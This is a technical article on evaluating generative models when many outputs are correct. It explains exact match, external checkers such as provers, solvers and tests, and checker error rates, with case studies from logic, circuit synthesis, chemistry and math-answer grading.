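# Scoring generative models when many outputs are correct: exact match and external checkers

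## What counts as a correct output, and the ways a score can be wrong

A generative model produces text, code, formulas or images in response to a prompt, which is usually a question or an instruction. Evaluators score a model by running it on a fixed set of prompts and reporting the share of its outputs that are correct. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, so a line of code can compare the model's letter with the stored one. But a prompt that asks for a program, a proof or a database query usually has many correct answers, often more than anyone could list, so comparing outputs with one stored answer marks other correct outputs wrong. For these tasks, evaluators use software that examines the output itself, such as a theorem prover or a set of tests, but this software also makes errors, which affect the score.

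If a prompt asks for an antiderivative of 2x, meaning a function whose slope at every point x equals 2x, the stored answer might be x², but x² + 7, (x + 1)² − 2x and infinitely many other answers are also correct. Lample and Charton (2019) met this problem in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, where they trained a neural network to solve integrals and differential equations. For the equation xy′ − y + x = 0, the stored solution was x log(c/x), where c can be any constant. The network could also answer x log(c) − x log(x), which computer algebra software can show is the same function, or xc − x log(x), which equals the stored solution only after a change of constant. So Lample and Charton substituted the network's formula into the equation and checked that the left side came to zero. For integrals, they differentiated the answer and compared the result with the function in the prompt.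 For another equation, they printed the network's ten highest-ranked answers. All ten were valid, but each was written differently, so comparing their text with the stored solution would have passed only one.

A prompt that asks for a program to sort a list also has many correct outputs, since programmers can choose among many sorting methods and write each one in many ways. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, gives figures for the human submissions in the system's training data that work out to roughly 330 correct programs per problem.

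Sometimes a stored answer is almost useless for scoring. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a model to find Lyapunov functions, which are functions whose existence proves that a system changing over time stays stable. If two quantities x and y each decay towards zero at a rate equal to their size, then ax² + by² is a Lyapunov function for every positive a and b. How often a model matches the stored a and b is a poor measure of its ability, and Alfarano, Charton and Hayat used external software to check its answers.

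### Valid set, reference, checker

The valid set of a prompt is the set of all outputs that are correct for it. The reference is the output, or short list of outputs, that the evaluator has stored for comparison. Exact-match accuracy is the share of the model's outputs that are identical to the reference, sometimes after light clean-up such as removing extra spaces. The evaluator wants to know the correct rate, p, which is the share of the model's outputs that lie in the valid set. A checker is a procedure outside the model that returns a verdict of accept, reject or inconclusive on an output. An inconclusive verdict means the checker ran out of time or could neither confirm nor refute the output. The acceptance rate, A, is the share of all outputs that the checker accepts.

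Exact match is a sensible choice when only one output is correct. The *Equivalence Match* page in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym documentation recommends it for closed answer sets, such as multiple-choice letters. The page warns that string comparison fails for mathematics, where x(x + 1) and x² + x are different strings for the same expression.

Which outputs count as correct depends on what the evaluator wants. A contest program that prints the right answers too slowly breaks the contest's rules, even though its output is correct. AlphaCode's developers manually inspected one accepted program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had solved. They found that 4% of the programs gave wrong answers, and 46% were either wrong or too slow. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, raise the same question about reasoning, since an evaluator who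 cares about valid reasoning has to count a right answer reached through flawed steps as wrong.

Logic problems can also have several correct answers. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked a model to fill in the missing assumption of a theorem that ends "then a + x = a + y". The reference was x = y. The answer y = x is equally correct, and "x = 0 and y = 0" also makes the theorem true, though it covers fewer cases. The assumption "False" makes it true as well, because anything follows from a falsehood, but the resulting theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true for a trivial reason and useless. The evaluator decides whether to count such answers as valid, and every rate below depends on that decision.

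### One hundred outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, and experts who read them all find that 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Of the 60 correct outputs, 35 match the reference. A checker accepts 50 of the correct outputs and 2 of the wrong ones.

| | Checker accepts | Checker does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

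Exact match gives the model 35% and the checker gives it 52%, but 60 of its 100 outputs are correct. Exact match rejected 25 correct outputs because they differ from the reference. The checker's score is only 8 points too low, but it judged 12 outputs wrongly. It rejected ten correct outputs and accepted two incorrect ones, which partly offset the ten in the score. If it had accepted ten incorrect outputs, its score would have been exactly 60%, even with 20 wrong verdicts.

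Checker recall, s, is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, here 50/60 or 83.3%. The false-accept rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, here 2/40 or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 50/52 or 96.2%. Each has a different denominator, so knowing one isn't enough to calculate the others.

Exact match is a very strict checker. In the example, its recall is 35/60, or 58.3%, and its false-accept rate is zero as long as the reference is right. But references are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python programming problems.

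Someone comparing two models wants p, while someone who plans to discard every output the checker rejects wants precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that if the model keeps answering until the checker accepts an answer, the correctness of the final answer approaches the checker's precision. If the 100 outputs above were all attempts at one prompt, filtering would raise correctness from 60% to about 96%.

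### Two meanings of "true-positive rate"

"True-positive rate" usually has the meaning it has in medical testing, where it is the share of sick people whom a test detects. For a checker, it is the share of correct outputs accepted, which is checker recall. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically generated checkers, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* both use the term this way. Other writers use it for the share of a model's own outputs that are correct. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in open-source software with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Reviewers assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. Anthropic calls this kind of figure a true-positive rate. If each reported flaw counts as an output, this figure is a correct rate.

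*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), by the security software company Semgrep, reports a "true positive rate" of 14% and a "false positive rate" of 86% for Claude Code. The two add up to 100% because both are shares of the reported flaws. In the medical sense, they need not add up to 100%. Semgrep could not have computed the medical true positive rate, which is the share of all real flaws that the tool found, because nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained. Semgrep notes that it could not measure what the tools had missed.

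"False-positive rate" also has two meanings. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) it is the share of incorrect answers that the checker accepts, which is f. The AlphaCode paper uses it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 100% minus precision, and reports that extra tests and the removal of poorly tested problems cut this rate from 62% to 4%. In the 100-output example the two meanings give similar figures, 5% and 3.8%, but they can differ widely when the model is weak. If a checker with the same s and f examines a model with only 5 correct outputs in 100, it accepts about 4 of the 5 correct outputs and about 5 of the 95 wrong ones. More than half of what it accepts is then wrong, although f is still 5%. AlphaCode's 62% came from problems with a million sampled programs each, most of them presumably wrong, so it may reflect the model as much as the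 tests.

The table gives the names used from here on, with the values from the example.

| Name | Share of | Example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate, p | all outputs that are correct | 60% | accuracy; sometimes "true-positive rate" |
| Acceptance rate, A | all outputs that the checker accepts | 52% | raw score, pass rate |
| Checker recall, s | correct outputs that the checker accepts | 83.3% | sensitivity, true-positive rate |
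| False-accept rate, f | wrong outputs that the checker accepts | 5% | false-positive rate, 1 − specificity |
| Precision | accepted outputs that are correct | 96.2% | 1 − "false-positive rate" in AlphaCode's sense |

### How the acceptance rate depends on the correct rate

A fraction p of the outputs is correct, and the checker accepts a fraction s of those, which contributes sp to the acceptance rate. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, is wrong, and the checker accepts a fraction f of those, which contributes f(1 − p). Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so the two parts add up to the whole:

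A = s p + f (1 − p)

In the example this is 0.833 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52. The same equation appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a paper on using one language model to grade another. In that paper, θ is the correct rate and p is the acceptance rate, so the two notations are easy to confuse.

The equation can be rearranged as A = f + (s − f)p, so the acceptance rate is f for a model that is never right and rises linearly with the model's correct rate p. With the example's numbers, A = 0.05 + 0.783p, and a model whose correct rate rises by 10 points gains only 7.8 points on the checker. The acceptance rate equals the correct rate at p = f/(1 − s + f), which is about 23% here. The checker's score is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the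 example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge gives a score of 30% to a model that is always wrong, and it overstates the correct rate of every model below 75%.

The equation is exact when s and f describe the outputs being scored. It can mislead when an evaluator measures s and f on one model and applies them to another. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that at first rejected 68% of wrong answers but only 17% after the model producing them became stronger, so f rose from 32% to 83%. The same checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. When s and f do carry over, an evaluator with good estimates of both can solve the equation for p.

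Some published scores measure whether any of several attempts is correct, rather than p. Lample and Charton counted an equation as solved if any of up to 50 answers from their network was valid. For second-order differential equations, this raised the score from 43.0% with one answer to 81.2% with 50. This is fine when the checker is reliable, as theirs nearly was, but extra attempts multiply false accepts. If a model cannot solve a prompt at all and the checker has f = 5%, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong answers would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, assuming independent errors. Errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated, so the real figure is probably lower, though still well above 5%.

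### Sound and complete checkers

A sound checker accepts only correct outputs, and a complete checker accepts every correct output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define both terms relative to a "ground truth", an imaginary judge that always gives the right answer. They add that a checker cannot in general be both sound and complete.

A sound checker has f = 0, so A = sp. Since s is at most 1, the acceptance rate is a lower bound on the correct rate. A complete checker has s = 1, so A = p + f(1 − p), and the acceptance rate is an upper bound because f(1 − p) cannot be negative. In the example, a checker that accepted the same 50 correct outputs and no wrong ones would have an acceptance rate of 50%, and one that accepted all 60 correct outputs and the same 2 wrong ones would have a rate of 62%.

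Either bound can be uninformative. A checker that rejects everything is sound but gives every model a lower bound of zero, and one that accepts everything is complete but gives every model an upper bound of 100%. To judge how tight a bound is, the evaluator needs a rough estimate of the other rate, which is s for a sound checker and f for a complete one.

Inconclusive verdicts can make a score inaccurate. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one, but sometimes runs out of time. It accepts 50 outputs out of 100, rejects 30 and gives no answer on 20. The correct rate is then between 50% and 70%, depending on how many of the 20 are correct. Alfarano and his coauthors counted such cases as wrong, which gives the lower end of the range, and they say that their accuracies "may be underestimated" as a result. Reporting the number of inconclusive verdicts is easy and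 lets readers work out the upper end.

The word "sound" means different things in different fields. Researchers call a dynamic analysis, which runs the program, sound if it warns only of true bugs, and a static analysis, which reads the code without running it, sound if it catches all bugs (Smaragdakis, 2016, talk abstract). If we treat the absence of a warning as acceptance, a sound static analysis is also sound in the sense used here, since a program it passes has no bugs. A sound dynamic analysis is instead complete, because it never rejects a correct program.

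### Provers, solvers and tests

A theorem prover is a program that builds or checks a formal proof, in small logical steps, that a statement follows from its assumptions. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, or shows that none exist. A test suite is a set of inputs on which the evaluator runs a program, with the results a correct program should give.

When a prover finds a proof, the formal statement is true, but a true statement may be too hard for it to prove. Rabe and his colleagues used a prover that could prove only about 58% of a set of known theorems, so they report the share of their model's statements that it proved as a lower bound on the share that is true. Solvers can also confirm correct outputs, and can confirm more of them when given more time. When Alfarano and his coauthors ran a solver on Lyapunov functions they knew to be correct,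 it confirmed 82.6% within ten minutes and 94.1% within an hour, and called none of them incorrect.

Tests are good at showing that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass them. A sorting program that drops repeated numbers will turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and pass. A test with a repeated number would expose that fault, but others could still go undetected, because no finite number of tests covers every possible list. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can show that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Scores from test suites therefore tend to be too high, whereas scores from proof search tend to be too low.

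Both tendencies have exceptions. A proof guarantees only the formal statement, which may not express what the prompt asked for. A test suite is complete only if its tests require nothing beyond the task. If the task is to sort people by age, a test that expects two people of the same age in one particular order will reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. In one study they cover, language models wrote the tests for software repairs, and 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

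## How much exact match misses

When the references are right, exact match is a sound checker, and its only errors are correct outputs that it rejects. How many it rejects depends on how often a correct output happens to be the stored one. Let E be exact-match accuracy, and let s be the share of the model's correct outputs that are identical to the reference. Then

E = p × s

This is A = sp with string comparison as the checker. In the example of 100 outputs, it gives 60% × 58.3% = 35%.

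The correct rate p depends on the model and the prompts, but s also depends on the habits of whoever wrote the reference. Suppose every prompt in a test has two correct answers, and the reference writer picked the shorter one 90% of the time. A model that is always right and also picks the shorter answer 90% of the time, independently of the reference, matches it on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. A model that always gives the shorter answer scores 90%, and one that always gives the longer answer scores 10%, although all three are right every time. A model can therefore gain exact-match points without giving more correct answers by learning the reference writer's habits, which is likely if it trains on outputs from the same source.

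When answers are easy to check, evaluators can measure s, the share of correct outputs that match the reference. They run the checker on each output that differs from the reference, then divide the exact-match score by the fraction of all outputs that are correct.

### Formulas with many solutions

*Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, 2020) provides an early, clean measurement of how much exact match misses. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to solve formulas in two logics. A propositional formula joins variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a solution sets variables to true or false so that the formula is true. Linear temporal logic adds time, so a formula can express, for example, that a grant eventually follows every request. Its solutions are traces, infinite sequences of states that obey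 the formula. Hahn and colleagues wrote each trace as a finite beginning plus a loop that repeats forever.

The reference solutions came from classical software. For a temporal formula, the data generator used the Spot toolkit to build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula, searched it for an accepted trace, and stored the one it found. For a propositional formula, it used a solver to find a minimal set of variable settings that guarantees the formula is true, and left the other variables free. Each formula had one stored solution, often out of many, and the choice depended on the software's internals.

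For the formula "b or not (a and d)", the stored solution was a = false, which makes "a and d" false and the whole formula true, whatever b and d are. The network answered d = false, which works for the same reason, and b = true would also work. These are the three shortest solutions, but a solution may also set more variables than it needs to. Each of a, b and d can be true, false or left out, which gives 27 combinations. Of these, 19 guarantee that the formula is true, but exact match accepts only the stored one.

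Temporal formulas can also have more than one correct trace. One example requires b to hold until a does, and a to hold until it is false. The stored trace and the network's trace both satisfy this formula. In the stored trace, a is false and b is true at first, and then a becomes true. In the network's trace, a is true at first and then becomes false.

Hahn and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it satisfied the formula, whether or not it matched the stored solution. They do not name the program they used to check this, but they point out that verifying a trace is much easier than finding one. A propositional assignment can be checked by filling in its values and trying every setting of the variables it leaves out. The table gives their results, with s calculated as exact match divided by correct rate.

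| Test formulas | Exact match | Correct | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, patterns common in practice | 69.1% | 96.8% | 71% |
| Temporal, random | 83.8% | 98.5% | 85% |
| Temporal, random, longer than in training | 67.6% | 92.2% | 73% |
| Propositional, random | 58.1% | 96.5% | 60% |
| Propositional, random, longer than in training | 35.8% | 86.1% | 42% |
| Propositional, harder formulas with up to 15 variables | 56.6% | 65.1% | 87% |
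| Temporal, trained on random, tested on patterns | 1.0% | 24.7% | 4% |
| Temporal, trained on patterns, tested on random | 0.5% | 38.5% | 1% |

Exact match missed 28 points of correct answers on the practical patterns and 38 on random propositional formulas. The size of the miss varies too much for evaluators to correct scores by adding a fixed amount. Exact-match scores were nearly equal on the random propositional formulas and the harder ones, at 58.1% and 56.6%, but the correct rate was 31 points lower on the harder ones. Exact match probably missed less on the harder formulas because the generator kept adding conditions to them until one more would have left no solution. Such formulas have few solutions, so a correct answer is more likely to be the stored one.

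Exact match also exaggerates how much worse the networks do on unfamiliar input. On propositional formulas longer than any in training, the exact-match score fell by 22 points and the correct rate by 10. The last two rows of the table show networks trained on one kind of formula and tested on the other. These networks solved a quarter of the formulas in one direction and more than a third in the other, although their exact-match scores suggest that almost nothing carried over.

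Exact match can also exaggerate the differences between models. Hahn and colleagues compared 14 network configurations on random temporal formulas. From the worst to the best, exact match rose 5.8 points (78.0% to 83.8%), while the correct rate rose only 1.4 points (97.1% to 98.5%). Most of the gain in exact match was closer agreement with Spot.

Some prompts have no reference answer. Hahn and colleagues collected 5,704 temporal formulas on which Spot had run for over a minute without an answer. Their best network solved 83% of them, but its exact match score is 0% because there were no reference answers to match. A test set built from a solver's answers leaves out the problems the solver couldn't solve in time, which may be where a new model is most useful.

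These networks learned from the solver's own solutions, which should raise s. A general-purpose language model has had no such training, so its s could well be lower than the 60% to 87% that the networks reached on familiar formulas. It may be much lower, since in the last two rows even networks trained on Spot's answers to other formulas rarely matched Spot's answers.

### The same data in reverse

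Exact match also depends on the direction of the task. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis, 2024) swapped the input and output in Hahn's random temporal data, so that the model reads a trace and writes a formula that the trace obeys. The paper trained three types of network and used Spot to check about 99,000 predictions from each, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. Between 94.4% and 98.2% of the formulas were correct on average, but about 1% matched the reference. On nearly the same pairs, exact match is 84% when the model writes the trace and about 1% when it writes the formula.

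Most of this is due to the references, which were randomly generated and often contain redundant parts. For one trace, all nine networks answered that d is false at the start and b is always true. The reference has the same content plus a nested condition that is redundant for that trace, and no sensible model would reproduce that condition.

However, checking only whether a formula holds for its trace can be too lenient. The formula "true" holds for every trace, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. To test for this, İsık and colleagues calculated, for 1,000 predictions, the share of the other traces that each formula rules out. The average was 95% for one of their best networks, so trivial answers can't account for its high correct rate. Exact match doesn't need this test, because a trivial answer passes only if the reference is just as trivial.

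### Circuits

In hardware design, too, checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one. Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, trained a transformer to read a temporal-logic specification and write a circuit that meets it, as a text list of gates and connections. The tool Strix supplied one reference circuit per specification, although infinitely many circuits satisfy any specification that can be met. They checked the transformer's circuits with nuXmv, a model checker, which is a program that determines whether a design obeys a formula for every possible sequence of inputs.

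One specification describes an arbiter that must eventually grant each of two requests but never both at once. The network's circuit ignores the requests and alternates between the two grants. It is the smallest circuit that satisfies the specification.

With one attempt per specification, 53.1% of the circuits were correct and 31.0% matched the reference, so s was 58%. Schmitt and colleagues' headline figures are higher, 78.7% and 45.8%, because they count a success if any of the network's 16 candidates passes. On average, 4.6 of the 16 candidates (29%) were correct. These figures all describe the same network, so a report that gives only one should say how many attempts the network had.

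Half of the specifications in their data cannot be met by any circuit. The right answer to such a specification is a circuit that plays the environment and defeats every attempt to meet it. The two scores rank the two halves in opposite order:

| Single attempt | Exact match | Correct | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications that a circuit can meet | 39.0% | 50.8% | 77% |
| Specifications that no circuit can meet | 23.0% | 55.4% | 42% |

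With 16 candidates the reversal is sharper. The exact match rate is 52.6% on specifications that can be met and 39.0% on those that can't, but the correct rate is 70.7% on the first group and 86.7% on the second. A developer who relied on exact match would try to improve the network on the half where it was already doing better.

### Rewriting the question so that one answer is right

Where no practical checker exists, evaluators often keep exact match and try to raise s towards 100%. They can do this by changing the question, the form of the answer, or the number of references.

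*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models on current Australian clinical policy, shows that exact match can reject correct answers when questions leave the wording open. The models answered each question twice, once unaided and once with the relevant policy clause. In an early version, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs (5.5%) were marked wrong both times, and the benchmark classed these as failures of reasoning. Many of these answers differed from the key only in wording or formatting. Models had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or "only if clinically necessary" where it had "clinically necessary". One answer failed because it contained an en dash where the key had a hyphen.

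The developers kept exact match but turned some of the questions into a choice from a fixed list. In a later version, the supposed reasoning failures fell to 81 of 3,398 pairs (2.4%). The number of pairs also changed, so the rewriting may not explain the whole drop. The developers accept that the models may have known the answers but worded them differently, or that the list may have made the questions easier. The new format can still catch mistakes. On one rewritten question, 13 answers chose "no exception applies" even though the clause given to the model allowed for exceptional circumstances.

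Lists of options also let models guess. With five options, a model that knows nothing is right 20% of the time, and one that knows half the answers scores 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%, so rewriting the questions replaces a score that was too low with one that is too high. It also changes the skill being tested, since recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.

An open question can be scored fairly against a single reference only if it states every choice that affects the answer. If someone asks for "average pollution by borough", one analyst may average over sensors and another over days, and both are reasonable. Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, surveyed benchmarks that ask questions about tables of data. Of the 23 in their overview, 14 use exact matching for at least some answers, usually comparing the resulting value or table rather than the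 query text. They also had a language model judge whether each question allowed more than one reading, and in all but two of the benchmarks it found that more than half did. A score on such a question partly measures whether the model being tested guessed the intended reading.

### Canonical forms

A canonical form is a standard way of writing something, so that different spellings of the same thing become identical. For example, chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES. Both CCO and OCC stand for ethanol in SMILES, and software can convert either string into the standard one.

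This helps with retrosynthesis, where a model reads a target molecule and proposes ingredients that would react to form it. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) counts a prediction as an exact match if its canonical form equals that of the stored ingredients. But as *RETRO SYNFLOW* (2025) points out, several different sets of ingredients can produce the same molecule, and some of them may appear nowhere in the dataset. Canonical forms don't help here because they only merge different spellings of the same answer. For the same reason, exact match would still have rejected the answer from the network that set d to false instead of a. In mathematics, canonical forms can deal with variants such as 1/2 and 0.5, though they have other difficulties there.

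So chemists add a second score, called round-trip accuracy. Another trained model predicts what the proposed ingredients would produce, and the proposal passes if the prediction is the target molecule. *RetroDFM-R* (2025), a language model trained to reason about these reactions, scored 87.7% with its top-ranked proposals. The true rate of correct proposals could be higher or lower, because the checking model can reject correct proposals and accept wrong ones. *DiffER²* (2026) notes that one cause of these errors is that benchmarks usually leave out the reagents, the helper chemicals that a reaction needs, so the checking model has to infer them. The score also depends on details such as how evaluators treat invalid strings, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

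Round-trip accuracy can still show differences that exact match misses. *DiffER²* has two versions, one of which samples in a way that encourages varied proposals. The versions differed more in round-trip accuracy than in exact match, as we would expect if some of the added variety consists of workable reactions that aren't in the dataset.

### Lists of acceptable answers

The remaining remedy is to store several references and accept a match with any of them. This is easy to do with exact match, but Gomm and colleagues found no benchmark in their survey that did it. If every reference is right, adding more can raise s but never lower it, and s remains a lower bound on the correct rate. Writing a complete list is difficult, and evaluators increasingly use language models to do it.

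In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models list every correct answer. In each of the main experiment's 240 problems, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had to list every word that fits. In a separate task, the same model judged the words one at a time. The correct lists came from code that applied each rule exactly. The score, F1, combines the share of valid words that the model listed with the share of listed words that are valid, and it reaches 1 only for a perfect list.

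Models scored higher at judging than at listing. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, F1 rose from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.48 in the largest for listing, and from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging. Two stronger commercial models, run without step-by-step reasoning, showed the same pattern. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96.

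When those two models could reason before answering, even at a low setting, their listing scores rose to 0.98 and 0.96, and the gap almost disappeared. Asking for the rule as a short Python function instead of a list of words worked even for small models. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 models, F1 was between 0.98 and 1.00. So if a rule defines the valid set, it is better to store the rule and run it as a checker than to store a list.

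Many sets of correct answers are not defined by an exact rule. Chen and colleagues also asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to list all the words that fit each of 2,400 definitions, and checked its lists against WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The lists contained 50.7% of the words that WordNet gives for these definitions, and 2,157 of the lists missed at least one word. On number problems with an exact rule, such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5", the same model's lists contained 92.6% of the valid numbers.

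For exact match, the share of the model's correct answers that are on the list matters more than the share of all valid answers the list covers. When a smaller Qwen2.5 model answered the synonym questions, the lists lacked about half of the valid words but only 11% of the model's valid answers. Both models probably favour common words, so short lists miss fewer correct answers than their coverage suggests. A model that prefers rarer words would have more of its correct answers marked wrong.

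The lists also accept some wrong answers. Of the smaller model's answers that the lists accepted, 26% were not in WordNet. The model gave a WordNet answer 56.7% of the time, so these figures imply that the lists accepted about 68% of its answers, 11 points more than WordNet did. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so part of the excess may be correct answers. But if a list contains wrong entries, its score is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

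Wrong entries are easier to find than missing ones, because a reviewer can check each entry on the list but has to think of the missing ones unaided. Chen and colleagues planted two wrong words in some synonym lists, deleted two valid words from others, and asked models to correct them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model caught 71% of the wrong words and restored 10% of the missing ones. The largest one caught 86% and restored 38%, but it also added more than five unsupported words per list to lists that needed no correction. On the word-rule problems, GPT-5.1 caught 94% of planted errors and restored 64% of deletions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete. After adjusting for these unneeded additions, its success at finding omissions was not clearly above zero.

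Chen and colleagues also report on a school-assessment system they ran, in which models wrote the answer keys. Among its failed open-format questions, an automated grader attributed 316 to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. The evidence is weak, because the grader repeated its "fail" verdicts only 25% of the time when it saw the same open-format questions again, and Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as a sign of direction only. In the synonym lists, by contrast, wrong entries outweighed missing ones. Together, these results suggest that evaluators should test a list for both errors before they trust its scores. One quick test is to try a known right answer that did not come from the list's author. In the study's programming task, where models wrote test suites instead of lists, discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program cut the rate of false rejections from 58–92% to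 about 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the suites passed.

### When exact match is the right choice

When a prompt has only one valid answer, exact match accepts nearly all correct outputs, and a more elaborate checker would add errors. Such answers include multiple-choice letters, dates in a fixed format, and names from a closed list. Exact match also suits tasks whose goal is agreement with the reference, such as copying a passage word for word.

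If the references are right, the exact-match score is a quick lower bound on the correct rate. A score of 95% may be good enough because it understates the correct rate by at most 5 points, whereas a score of 35% could understate it by as much as 65.

Comparing two models by exact match is safe only if s is about the same for both, which an evaluator can test by checking a modest number of outputs. Suppose two models each match the reference on 60% of prompts. An expert reads 100 of the first model's mismatched outputs, picked at random, and finds that 30 are correct, so the model's correct rate is about 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72%. If 60 of 100 such outputs from the second model are correct, its correct rate is about 84%, and the models tied only because the references don't cover every correct output.

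If prompts have many valid answers and nearly all of a model's correct outputs are identical to the references, the model may have seen those references in training.

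## Comparing final answers: string rules, computer algebra and model judges

Some questions have a single right answer that people can write in many ways, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 50%, which makes exact match unreliable. To avoid this problem, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems released in 2021, so that each final answer is unique after normalisation (rewriting it in a standard form) and exact match can score it. This works only if the normalising program catches every variant that models write. In a 2026 audit of four widely used configurations, the programs missed between 5% and 46% of the correct variants they were supposed to handle.

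### From response to verdict

Evaluators usually check a final answer in steps, starting with the one that takes the least compute, and stop as soon as one step accepts it. Before any comparison, a program has to find the answer in a response that may run to thousands of words. Prompts often ask the model to put its answer in a box using a command from LaTeX, the notation most mathematicians use to type formulas. If there is no box, the program may look for a phrase such as "the answer is", or take the last number. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction rule can move a MATH score by up to 10 points. An evaluator who counts a missing box as a wrong answer is also measuring whether the model follows formatting instructions.

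The program then normalises the text by removing spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop and sometimes units. If the result still differs from the reference and both are numbers, it compares their values. It usually allows a small difference, called a tolerance, because a decimal such as 85.71 can only approximate 600/7.

Next, computer algebra software tests whether the two expressions are equal. SymPy, a Python library, can subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the result to zero, which works for x(x + 1) and x² + x. No algorithm can settle every such comparison, so the program needs a time limit, and some comparisons remain undecided. Finally, a language model acting as a judge decides whether each answer that no earlier step accepted means the same as the reference.

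The table takes four correct answers through these steps.

| | "1/2." | "0.5" | "x = 3 or x = 1" | "180 minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, 3 | 3 hours |
| Normalised text | Match, without the full stop | No match | No match, different order | No match |
| Numbers | – | Match | Not a single number | No match, 180 and 3 |
| Computer algebra | – | – | Match, if the program reads both as sets | Match, if the program converts units |
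| Judge | – | – | Should accept | Should accept |

Rules that correctly accept the last two answers can also accept wrong ones. A program that ignores order accepts the point (3, 1) when the reference is the point (1, 3). If the reference is "3 hours", a program that strips units accepts "3 minutes" and rejects "180 minutes". So the program has to be told what kind of object the question asks for, which may not be clear from the answer's text, since (1, 3) can be a point or an interval.

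Whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The first is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded π.

### Testing the rules with rewritten references

A simple way to test a checker is to submit the reference answer as the answer to be scored. Hugging Face, which makes the popular checker Math-Verify, reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) extended this test to find which ways of writing an answer cause the failures.

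Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from existing collections of mathematics problems, including MATH, and the other 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in those collections. A program applied 43 transformations to them. Some preserve meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form, and others change it, such as adding one to a number. A checker makes an error when it rejects a variant of the first kind or accepts one of the second, so nobody has to label the variants. Xin reported boxes, units and text prefixes separately, because not all checkers are meant to handle them.

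The audit covered Math-Verify in its default LaTeX mode, Math-Verify in a mode that reads only plain expressions, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a cascade. The cascade compares the text, then the numbers with a tolerance of 0.01% of the reference, then the expressions in SymPy. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the published percentages cover different sets of variants. The last column, calculated from Xin's counts, compares all four on the same 31,266 variants.

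| Configuration | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all variants |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Text, numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain mode | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser lost its lead because it rejected every rewritten set and unreduced fraction. The cascade never rejected a correct variant, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. An evaluator could send these cases to another checker if the cascade reported them as inconclusive.

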